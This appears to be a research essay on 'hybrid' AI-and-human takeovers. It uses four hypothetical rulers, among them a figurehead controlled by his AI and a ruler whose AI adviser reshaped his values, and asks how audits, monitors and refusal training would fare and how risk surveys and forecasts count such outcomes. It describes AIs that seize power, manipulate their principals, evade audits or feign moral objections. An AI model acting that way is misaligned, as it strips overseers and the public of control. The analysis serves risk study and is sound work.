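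But the parallels have limits. Unlike a training process that produces a bad goal by chance, a person who plants a backdoor can study the auditors' tests, train the AI to pass them, and fear prison. The definition also leaves out some of the hardest cases. Bob buys legal software and seizes no power, and the two rulers who darken their cities because they fear each other may both hold office legitimately. The ruler whose adviser drifted did seize power, but he is now as much the AI's victim as its partner.

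### The dictator who fails at alignment

Rob Bensinger, replying to Byrnes in the comments on Krueger's post, offered a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become dictator but fails to align his AI, the result counts as an accident, because his goals make no difference if he is completely unable to achieve them. The events would look much the same as if a well-meaning developer had lost control.

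The rule works well for the figurehead, who can no longer achieve anything that the AI opposes. It is harder to apply to the others, because none of them has failed completely. The ruler with the drifted adviser won his coup and has held office for ten years, but he hasn't made the country rich. The ruler in the bargain gets his protection, and the changed ruler gets everything he now wants. Someone applying the rule would have to decide how much failure is enough and when to check. A coup that looks like successful misuse in its third year may look like an accident in its tenth, and reclassifying it would lower the estimated risk of misuse and raise the estimated risk of accidents.

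The would-be dictator's intention also matters more for prevention than Bensinger's rule suggests. A well-meaning developer would probably not have hidden the AI's loyalties from auditors or rushed it into the army. If police had arrested the would-be dictator in time, his misaligned AI might never have controlled any drones.

### Whose values would win?

Another reason to keep the distinction is that a human victory and an AI victory might not be equally bad. In his note comparing them, Davidson first says that he expects future AIs, on average, to meet human moral standards better than humans do. Today's AIs seem to him more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He adds that evolution often rewarded human selfishness, whereas developers can watch an AI constantly and try to reward only good behaviour.

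The AIs and humans who take over aren't average ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values score 40, 50 or 60 out of 100 with equal probability, that AI values score 20, 70 or 90 with equal probability, and that any human or AI scoring below 45 seizes power. AIs score higher on average, at 60 against 50, but the AI that seizes power scores 20 and the human scores 40. Davidson thinks that AI values are harder to predict than human ones, so considering only successful takeovers lowers the estimate of AI values more than the estimate of human values.

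He then gives reasons to discount this. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on its willingness to respect the law and human control, so developers might fail to instil that willingness and still give the AI fairly good goals. He also expects AIs to care about things that people would recognise. But future AIs may train mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity more than kindness, and they might fill the future with something people see little value in.

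A human who seized control of the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed. He might behave better once he was secure, since he would have less to gain by harming anyone, but security would not restrain the vengefulness and sadism that Davidson also fears.

One reader of Davidson's note said that its arguments had made human takeover seem better on average. Another objected that AIs trained by reward often learn goals nobody intended, and that an AI takeover is more likely to end in human extinction, since almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. A third reader doubted that history supports this, because even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and a tyrant who could replace everyone with AIs might do so. The second reader answered that most human desires are about other humans, and that people who survive under a tyrant may one day be free of him. The possibility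 of later freedom is the strongest point on either side, because it doesn't depend on knowing what the tyrant or the AI would want.

A hybrid outcome doesn't necessarily fall halfway between misuse and misalignment, because the public may suffer from the vices of both the human and the AI. In the bargain, for example, the ruler can have his revenge while the AI takes the electricity. A cruel figurehead, however, can do little harm unless the AI carries out his wishes.

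The comparison matters most when a safeguard makes one takeover less likely and the other more likely. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a measure cuts the risk of human takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 12%. It is worth adopting only if a human takeover would be more than half as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who had merged the two risks would see the total fall from 20% to 18% and approve the measure without comparing how bad the two outcomes would be.

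### When alignment helps the plotter

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that some of the main methods of aligning AI plausibly reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. Someone who wants to misuse an AI can't carry out a long plan with it unless they can direct it. Methods that make an AI predictable and useful therefore reduce the danger that it will take over, but make it a better tool for misuse. For example, training an AI to be helpful and honest also makes it more likely to share dangerous information. Developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around this, and a little further training can remove the refusals. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* goes further, and argues that the power of those who operate an obedient AGI would almost certainly lead to catastrophe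 eventually.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff can be avoided. An AI aligned with everyone's interests would have no outsiders to harm, though anyone able to retrain it could still give it other goals. They also distinguish static alignment, in which an AI's goals match a person's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the person changes. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a plotter, because his plans will change. But it wouldn't protect the ruler whose goals the AI had reshaped to match its own, because the AI would still agree with him. An AI that had kept to the goals he held at the time of the coup might have argued against the decree.

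Partial alignment may also bring the worst of both misuse and misalignment. An AI might be controllable enough to help with a coup but not enough to stay loyal afterwards, which is roughly what happened in the drifted adviser's country.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes a related conflict. Researchers worried about misinformation want AIs to make fewer factual errors, but those worried about takeover may object that this makes a scheming AI more competent. People would also trust a drifted adviser more readily about data centres if it never got a harvest figure wrong. Jha and colleagues recommend more precise terms for the sources of harm, which is nearly the opposite of Ngo's proposal.

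Some measures probably reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest slowing races between companies or countries, requiring independent risk assessments before deployment, and making developers liable for harm. They acknowledge that their argument is speculative and covers only a few technical methods.

### Which safeguards depend on who leads?

Alignment audits come closest to supporting Ngo, because auditors look for a hidden goal whether a person planted it or it arose by chance in training. But Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that audits did better, though still poorly, once auditors knew whom the model might be loyal to. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists how well existing defences work as a question for research. A good audit could expose the drifted adviser, but it would come too late for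 the figurehead. In the bargain case, it would tell the ruler nothing new. The changed ruler would probably approve of whatever the auditors found.

The same equipment can monitor humans and AIs, but somebody has to decide what counts as a violation and who is told about it. If the monitors report to the ruler, they can warn him about his AI but can't restrain him. To work whether the ruler or the AI is in charge, they would have to apply a rule that neither of them wrote and report to people outside the coalition. Even then, they could miss the drifted adviser and the changed ruler, because in both cases the AI does only what the ruler has approved.

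Giving more people access to powerful models weakens a human whose power rests on a monopoly of loyal AI, but if the AI itself is misaligned, wider access lets more copies act on the same bad goals. The ruler whose adviser has drifted would benefit from consulting a different company's model, but not another copy of his own. Neither would help the figurehead much, because his AI already controls the drones.

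The effects of obedience to operators depend even more on who leads. Obedience would stop the adviser's drift and return control of the country to the figurehead, but it would leave both dictatorships in place. In the bargain, the ruler would no longer have to give the AI anything in return for its help. In the case of the changed ruler, an obedient AI would carry out his decree at once.

Training AIs to refuse illegitimate orders restrains human leaders, and could have prevented all four cases if the AI had refused to help with the coup. Ten years after the coup, the ruler's decrees may be the only law, so an AI that judged legitimacy by current law would have no grounds to refuse them. Refusal also conflicts with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, because an AI that may reject orders might reject a justified order to shut down. A misaligned AI could pretend to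 have moral objections whenever an order was inconvenient. One remedy is to make the AI that can refuse orders separate from the AI that advises the ruler. If an independent system ran the drones and rejected unlawful orders from anyone, it could stop both the ruler and his adviser.

| Safeguard | Does it work the same whoever leads? | Cases it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | Nearly, though a human plotter can prepare the AI for them | Changed ruler and bargain; too late for the figurehead |
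| Monitoring | Only under outside rules and with outside supervisors | Drifted adviser and changed ruler |
| Wider access to models | No; it weakens a human monopoly but can spread a misaligned AI | Figurehead, and probably the changed ruler |
| Obedience to operators | No; it restrains the AI and strengthens the human | Changed ruler; the others remain dictatorships |
| Refusal of illegitimate orders | Only if the refusing AI is independent of the leader | All four, once the ruler's decrees count as law |

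None of the five would help the two competing countries, where the AIs are loyal and the orders may be legal, so the rulers need an agreement with each other.

Ngo's claim is therefore most useful before a coalition has won, when audits, security and independent checks can obstruct all its members at once. Afterwards, anyone trying to undo the result has to know who leads. If foreign governments offered safe exile to the ruler who bargained with the AI, his departure would deprive the AI of a partner it needs. If the figurehead accepted the same offer, the AI could replace him.

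## How do surveys and forecasts count hybrid outcomes?

No published survey or forecast appears to ask for the probability of a hybrid outcome. Forecasters have instead estimated the chances of extinction, disempowerment, AI takeover and dictatorship, and each of these terms covers only some of the four rulers. Nobody wrote the questions with such rulers in mind, so classifying the rulers requires guessing how a respondent would interpret each term. Most of the questions concern all of humanity, so this section again assumes that the ruler's country dominates the world.

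### Extinction or disempowerment

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Each respondent receives one of three similar questions at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The general version asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The control version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version adds a 100-year limit to the general one.

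AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 and published the results, its latest, in September 2026. On the general version of the question, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean answer of 18.2%, and about a quarter of them answered 25% or more. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

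In 2023, the median on the general version was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the latest survey, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose by only two points, probably because people tend to answer in round numbers. Since 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, a small shift in opinion could have caused the median to double.

The figurehead's country fits "disempowerment of the human species" best, since no human there can stop the AI. For the other three cases, the answer depends on what the respondent thinks it means for a species to lose power. A respondent who thinks it means that no human has any power would leave out the changed ruler, who still decides for himself. If it means that almost everyone has lost their say, all four cases count, and so does any ordinary dictatorship with a loyal AI. The drifted adviser's case may also not be "permanent", because the ruler could still refuse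 to sign.

The control version leaves out the dictator with a loyal AI, and it covers the figurehead even more clearly. It doesn't settle the case of the changed ruler, who can control his AI today but failed to control how it changed him over the previous ten years.

AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents have in mind. It added disempowerment to the question to include futures that would effectively be the end of humanity even if people survived. Some respondents commented on outcomes other than extinction, which suggests that they noticed the addition, but journalists often missed it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the 2023 survey, all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Readers of those headlines would not have known that the 5% might include a future in which everyone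 lives under a figurehead.

Asking more respondents the same question doesn't resolve the ambiguity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 language models from 33 developers and reports their answer in its title. The paper warns that the answers probably reflect published polls and the developers' training choices.

### Does the wording change the answers?

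In 2023, researchers gave higher answers to the control version of the question (mean 19.4%, median 10%) than to the general version, even though the general version should include every outcome the control version covers. Subtracting the control mean from the general mean should give the probability they put on disempowerment that doesn't come from losing control of AI, such as a dictatorship with loyal AI. The result is −3.2 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability.

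Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted himself. But 1,321 people answered the general version and 661 the control version, and chance alone would rarely produce such a gap between groups that large. The much smaller 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Naming a cause seems to have made people rate the catastrophe as more likely, so subtracting one published answer from another doesn't give the share of hybrid outcomes.

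AI Impacts also asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, respondents gave a mean of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This is much lower than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, even though that assumption should, if anything, raise the figure. The format may explain part of the difference, since one question had respondents divide 100% among five outcomes and the other asked for a single number.

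Some respondents may also not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. A reader commenting on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested this to explain an apparent inconsistency in the survey, then realised he had misread which questions were being compared. His idea could still be right, in which case some respondents who would count a benevolent AI ruling through a figurehead as disempowerment would not count it when asked about terrible outcomes.

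The dates respondents predict also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand why the two dates are so far apart.

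The largest effect on record comes from a 2023 report by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to AI Impacts, the institute gave some people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI Impacts knows of no other such result and doubts that it would hold up widely, because researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't.

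*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that adapted the general AI Impacts question and added the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was about 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. It is impossible to tell how much the added word contributed to this difference, because the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

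### Forecasts that count the dead

In its first large tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided having to define disempowerment by asking about deaths. It defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 at about 3%, a figure that IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* still cited in 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38%.

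This question excludes all four rulers as long as their subjects stay alive. It would include a ruler who survived with a court of 4,000 after everyone else died, whether he or his AI gave the orders. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has since used a lower threshold. In late spring 2026, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the institute asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Respondents can answer without deciding who would be in charge, but a hybrid outcome that killed nobody would still not count.

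Many of the figures researchers gave publicly in September 2026 were also about death. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neither figure shows how likely they think it is that people will survive but lose power.

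### When forecasters considered more kinds of harm

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The 11 sceptics included nine superforecasters, and the 11 concerned participants were all experts in the field. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

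The gap almost closed when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the whole period.

The result doesn't show that the two sides agree about futures in which people survive but lose control. The institute extended the period and widened the range of harms together, and the longer period alone may account for much of the agreement. The broader question also covers how people fare but not who rules them. It would count people made miserable through AI, whether a human or an AI was responsible, but not people living comfortably under a figurehead. An AI adviser that could change a ruler's convictions might also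 be able to keep his subjects reporting high well-being.

The institute also asked a question closer to effective control: when would AI replace humans as the main force that determines the future? The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. In the figurehead's country, AI has clearly replaced humans in this sense. By the prediction test, it has also done so in the country with the drifted adviser, although the ruler there could still refuse to sign. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields, so they disagreed mainly about whether such AI would soon take charge.

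The institute noted that its definition of "AI takeover" might not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad, and listed a better definition as future work. These answers are also more than three years old and come from a small group chosen because its members disagreed.

### Forecasts that separate humans from AIs

Some forecasters have divided the danger by who causes it. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely the catastrophe was to fit each of several scenarios. The 75 who replied disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

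One scenario was a hostile AI that quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the figurehead could belong there if the AI rose quickly. Two other scenarios were slower. In the first, AIs that seek influence gradually escape control. In the second, society pursues goals that are easy to measure until people can no longer steer it. The drifted adviser could fit either of these, and the competing countries come closest to the second. The list also included war, intentional misuse and an "other" category. The bargain involves both intentional misuse by the ruler and influence-seeking by the AI, so each respondent would have had to decide where to put it.

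Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated only the danger from misaligned AI. He multiplied the probabilities of six claims about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation (65%).
2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
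3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. Their power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The case of a dictator with a loyal AI does not satisfy the fourth claim, because the AI seeks power only as he intends. The figurehead case satisfies both the fourth and the fifth. The bargain probably does too, since "nearly all" leaves room for one ruler who keeps some power. In the case of the drifted adviser, the fifth claim is doubtful until the AI could survive a refusal. In the case of the changed ruler, a forecaster would have to decide whether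 giving him new convictions counts as seeking power over him.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, divided the risk differently in *My views on "doom"* (2023). He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That total included 22 points for AI takeover, 9 for most people dying for other reasons, and 15 for ruining the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned that he gives different numbers on different days.

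Christiano might have put the figurehead under takeover and the changed ruler under dystopia. But the 15 points cover whatever the other two categories leave out, so his 46% total would include any hybrid outcome he considered irreversible, and count it only once. The total therefore depends less on labels than the 22% does. It still depends on his judgment of what ruins the future, so it would omit a hybrid he considered tolerable.

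These figures are out of date, and Christiano has since become more worried about the near term. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Loss of control" would cover the figurehead, but someone who had regained full command of the AI after it changed his convictions might not think he had lost anything.

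Members of the AI Futures Project estimated the probability of human takeover, in which a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI takeover is avoided, and they add that the probability would be higher if it included small groups. The assumption excludes a chief executive who is his own AI's figurehead, because the AI has then taken over. It includes one whose AI has changed his values, if the forecaster thinks he still rules. Whether it includes a dictator with a drifted adviser depends on how much the adviser must decide before this counts as AI takeover. The members' guesses therefore differ because they disagree about the world, and possibly also because they count different outcomes as AI takeover.

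### Forecasts about regimes and concentrated power

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in 2026 of how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian. The index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, that way. If AI progress is rapid, experts see a roughly 25% chance that two more will join them by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expect the number to stay about the same.

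All four rulers took power in a coup, so the index would probably class their countries as authoritarian whether the ruler or the AI made the decisions. Countries that still hold free elections are more worrying cases for this measure. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, elected leaders approve almost everything Agent-5 proposes. An assessor who looked at elections and civil liberties might keep calling such a country a democracy for some time after its voters stopped affecting its decisions.

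Readers also have to check that the description of a published figure matches the question the panel was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP members what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed in line with a "rapid" scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario and corrected the wording after criticism, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecaster could be certain that progress would be rapid and still expect only 23% of the panel to agree.

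In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts chose the three AI risks, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. Power centralisation came second, with 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks. AI that pursues its own goals against human ones is a separate category, so someone worried about a hybrid of the two could use two of their three choices on it. When the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe, they rated only the risks they had expertise in. A specialist in concentrated power and a specialist in misalignment could therefore both have included the same hybrid outcome in their estimates, each under a different heading.

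The latest AI Impacts survey shows a similar split. Portfolio reports that around 70% of respondents thought authoritarian control of populations using AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A high rating can mean that a respondent thought the outcome was likely or that it would be terrible. Respondents worried about a dictator whose AI adviser's goals had drifted could have recorded that concern under either item.

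### Where each ruler would fall

The table gives the most natural reading of the main questions. "Unclear" means two careful respondents could agree on the facts of the case and still answer differently.

| Question | Drifted adviser | Figurehead | Changed ruler | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, general version | Unclear | Included | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Impacts, control version | Unclear | Included | Unclear | Unclear |
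| Forecasting Research Institute, deaths from AI | Excluded unless enough people die | Excluded unless enough people die | Excluded unless enough people die | Excluded unless enough people die |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI as the main force | Probably included | Included | Unclear | Unclear |
| Carlsmith, misaligned power-seeking | Unclear | Included | Unclear | Probably included |
| Christiano, ruined future | Included if irreversible | Included if irreversible | Included if irreversible | Included if irreversible |
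| AI Futures Project, chief executive as dictator | Unclear | Excluded | Probably included | Unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute, authoritarian states | Included | Included | Included | Included |

A survey could measure how much this ambiguity matters. Researchers could ask two random groups the general AI Impacts question, and tell one group that "disempowerment" includes a future in which a human holds office while AI makes the decisions. If the two groups gave similar answers, respondents either already count such futures or consider them too unlikely to affect their answers. To find out which, the researchers could describe the four rulers and ask how likely each is.

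## How large an error can double counting and omission cause?

Adding one forecaster's estimate for AI takeover to another's for human takeover can give a total that is off by as much as the probability of a hybrid outcome. The invented forecast below illustrates this with four mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility.

| Outcome | Symbol | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, with no human ruler even in name | *a* | 10% |
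| Human takeover, with the ruler really in control | *h* | 6% |
| Hybrid | *x* | 6% |
| Neither | *n* | 78% |

The true probability of a takeover of some kind is *a* + *h* + *x* = 22%.

### Totals and rankings

Suppose two forecasters both believe these figures, and a reader adds the first forecaster's probability of AI takeover to the second's probability of human takeover. If both forecasters count hybrids, they answer 16% and 12%, and the reader gets *a* + *h* + 2*x* = 28%. If both leave hybrids out, the reader gets *a* + *h* = 16%.

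Forecasters may also count only some hybrids, such as the figurehead but not the drifted adviser. If one forecaster counts a share *s* of the hybrid probability *x* and the other counts a share *t*, the sum is wrong by (*s* + *t* − 1)*x*. They can therefore disagree and still get a correct sum. For example, if both count the same half of the hybrids, they count that half twice and miss the other half, but the total is still 22%.

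In the example, the largest error is 6 points, or 27% of the true total. The error is largest relative to the true total when hybrids are the only danger, because double counting then doubles the total and omission reduces it to zero. If the reader also adds an estimate for gradual disempowerment, a future that fits all three labels is counted three times.

The choice of label can also change which danger looks bigger. AI takeover looks more likely (16% against 6%) if hybrids count as AI takeover, but human takeover looks more likely (12% against 10%) if they count as human takeover. The ranking can change whenever *x* is larger than the gap between *a* and *h*, which is 4 points here. The forecasters already agree on how likely every outcome is, so better forecasting wouldn't settle the ranking.

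### Estimates that assume no AI takeover

Some forecasters, including members of the AI Futures Project, have estimated the chance of human takeover assuming that AI takeover doesn't happen. If hybrids count as AI takeover, 84% of futures have no AI takeover and 6% have human takeover, so the conditional estimate is *h*/(1 − *a* − *x*) = 6/84, or 7.1%. If hybrids count as human takeover, it is (*h* + *x*)/(1 − *a*) = 12/90, or 13.3%.

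A reader can recover the total by multiplying the conditional estimate by the probability of no AI takeover and adding the probability of AI takeover. This doesn't work if the two numbers come from forecasters who use different conventions.

| AI takeover | Human takeover, given no AI takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 16%, with hybrids | 7.1%, without hybrids | 16% + 84% × 6/84 = 22% |
| 10%, without hybrids | 13.3%, with hybrids | 10% + 90% × 12/90 = 22% |
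| 16%, with hybrids | 13.3%, with hybrids | 16% + 84% × 12/90 = 27.2% |
| 10%, without hybrids | 7.1%, without hybrids | 10% + 90% × 6/84 = 16.4% |

In general, double counting makes the total too high by *xn*/(1 − *a*), and omission makes it too low by *xn*/(1 − *a* − *x*). These come to 5.2 and 5.6 points, slightly less than the 6 points in a plain sum.

The conditional question protects a single forecaster from double counting but not from omission. If she thinks hybrids belong under both labels, the assumption of no AI takeover removes them before she estimates human takeover, so she answers 16% for AI takeover and 7.1% for human takeover, and her total is right. If she thinks they belong under neither, she answers 10% and 6/90, or 6.7%, and her total is still 16%, which leaves out the hybrids.

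### How the list of outcomes changes the answers

So far the forecasters have had fixed beliefs and reported them exactly, but real people's answers also depend on how a question describes the possibilities. Tversky and Koehler (1994) argue in *Support Theory* that people judge an event more likely when its description lists specific ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. Estimates for two complementary possibilities tend to add up to 100%, but estimates for three or more tend to total over 100%. The excess grows when the same evidence fits several possibilities. For example, rapid progress in AI could make an AI takeover, a human takeover and a hybrid all seem more likely.

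To test the theory, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a patient who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living between one and ten years, or living longer. The average answers were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When medical students estimated only survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. Adding estimates from specialists in different AI risks may therefore give too high a total, even if the specialists' definitions don't overlap.

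Requiring the answers to add up to 100% doesn't remove the effect. In another experiment, 59 hospital doctors considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and put 50% on "none of the above". The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above". Gastroenteritis was on both lists, and its average probability was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second. Adding "hybrid" to a list of takeovers could similarly lower the probabilities people give to AI takeover and human takeover, as well as to "neither".

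A related bias, partition dependence, pulls people's answers towards equal shares across the listed categories. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found the bias in five studies and suggested that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

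*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a model that combines the support for an event with an equal share for each category. In a simple version, a person who believes an outcome has probability *p* reports (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*/*K*, where *K* is the number of categories and *w* is the weight on equal shares. If *w* is 0.1, the forecaster with the four outcomes above reports 7.9% for hybrids instead of 6%, and a total of 27.3% for the three takeovers instead of 22%. A yes-or-no question about takeover would have given 24.8%. The total also depends on the number of good outcomes listed. If the list split "neither" into two categories, the takeover total would fall to 25.8%.

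### How strong is the pull towards equal shares?

*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) showed that wording alone can change the categories people think of. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four of that paper's studies with 603 Americans. In one, participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of 100 applicants and read part of a recommendation for one of them. On average, they put her chance of an offer at 60% when the wording suggested two possibilities, and at 48% when it suggested comparing her with the other applicants.

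But the effect varied by question. Ding and Feldman found no clear difference when they asked about the best-performing share on a stock index, or when participants chose between $10 for certain and a bet on that share. Of the eleven effect sizes they compared with the originals, one was consistent, seven were smaller and three showed no signal. If the simple formula is right, their average answers imply a *w* of about 0.15 for the hottest day, 0.31 for the job offer and close to zero for the share. At 0.31, a forecaster who believed hybrids had a 6% chance would report almost 12%. Nobody knows which value applies to AI takeover, so an analyst can't simply correct a survey with a figure from these experiments.

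*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains partition dependence as the influence of a starting assumption that weakens as people gather evidence. Nobody has yet observed a hybrid outcome, so the weight may well be high for hybrids. Trading for money may not remove the bias either. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) had students trade contracts on sports results. When the researchers split one range of results into two contracts, the two together cost more than the single contract, and the gap lasted the full eight weeks. The Journalist's Resource reports that the researchers also found the bias in data on horse racing and in markets for economic indicators.

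It can also arise in conditional questions. *Partition-Edit-Count* (Fox, 2004) describes people who strike out the events that a condition excludes and count the ones that remain. A forecaster who assumes no AI takeover has three outcomes left if hybrids are a separate category, but only two if hybrids count as AI takeover. Equal shares would give human takeover a probability of one third in the first case and one half in the second, both far above 7.1%.

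### Would a hybrid category inflate the risk or correct an omission?

An estimate that rises after someone adds a category may be more accurate. The doctors who didn't see appendicitis on their list had probably given it too little weight, since it is a common cause of such pain. Forecasters who have never thought about a figurehead may be making the same mistake. But all four groups in the heart attack experiment gave higher figures than those in the medical literature. Redelmeier and colleagues could check the answers against hospital records, but forecasters of takeovers have no comparable records.

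Adding a category doesn't always raise the total. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski proposed that people understand a category through its typical members, and their experiments didn't confirm support theory's prediction about unpacking. In a 2004 study by Sloman and colleagues, people put the chance of death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" at 40%, but the chance of death from any disease at 55%. Unusual examples can apparently distract people from the common ones. A survey that illustrated "AI takeover" only with the ruler whose values have changed might therefore get lower estimates than one that gave no example.

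### Which repairs would help?

The simplest fix is to give every forecaster the same list of outcomes that don't overlap. This removes double counting and omission if everyone puts the same futures in the same category. The doctors in the abdominal pain experiment had such a list and knew that the patient had only one condition, but their answers still depended on how many diagnoses they saw. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, but say there is no simple way to eliminate the effect.

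Asking about formal and effective control separately would avoid having to choose between "human" and "AI". The first question would be whether a few humans will hold unchecked power in name, and the second whether AI will hold some or all of the power in fact.

| | AI holds some or all power in fact | AI holds none |
|---|---|---|
| A few humans hold power in name | Hybrid, 6% | Human takeover, 6% |
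| They don't | AI takeover, 10% | Neither, 78% |

The answers would be 12% for the first question and 16% for the second. The total could then be anywhere from 16%, if the second group includes every future in the first, to 28%, if the groups don't overlap, so the survey must also ask how often both are true. It must also define "power in fact", because the ruler with the drifted adviser passes the veto test but fails the prediction test. A democracy whose voters approve whatever an AI proposes would fall in the same cell of the grid as an AI takeover, so the survey also needs to ask whether people could take the power back. No published survey appears to have tried this.

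A tie-breaking rule takes less work. For example, a survey could count a future as AI takeover if the AI could carry out its plans over the ruler's objection, and as human takeover otherwise. Rob Bensinger's rule for the dictator who fails to align his AI is another candidate. Any clear rule gives the right total, but the ranking still depends on which rule is used, so the survey should also report the hybrid figure separately. Nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters apply such rules consistently to cases like the four rulers.

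Researchers could also randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different list of options, and compare the answers. Psychologists have used this design many times to detect partition dependence. If the simple formula held, researchers could use the design to correct the bias too. In the example, the yes-or-no question gives 24.8% and the four-way list gives 27.3%. Equal shares would give 50% for the first and 75% for the second. The two answers differ by *w* times that 25-point gap, so a difference of 2.5 points means that *w* is 0.1. Removing the pull toward equal shares from either answer recovers the original 22%. But if individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, a survey would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small.

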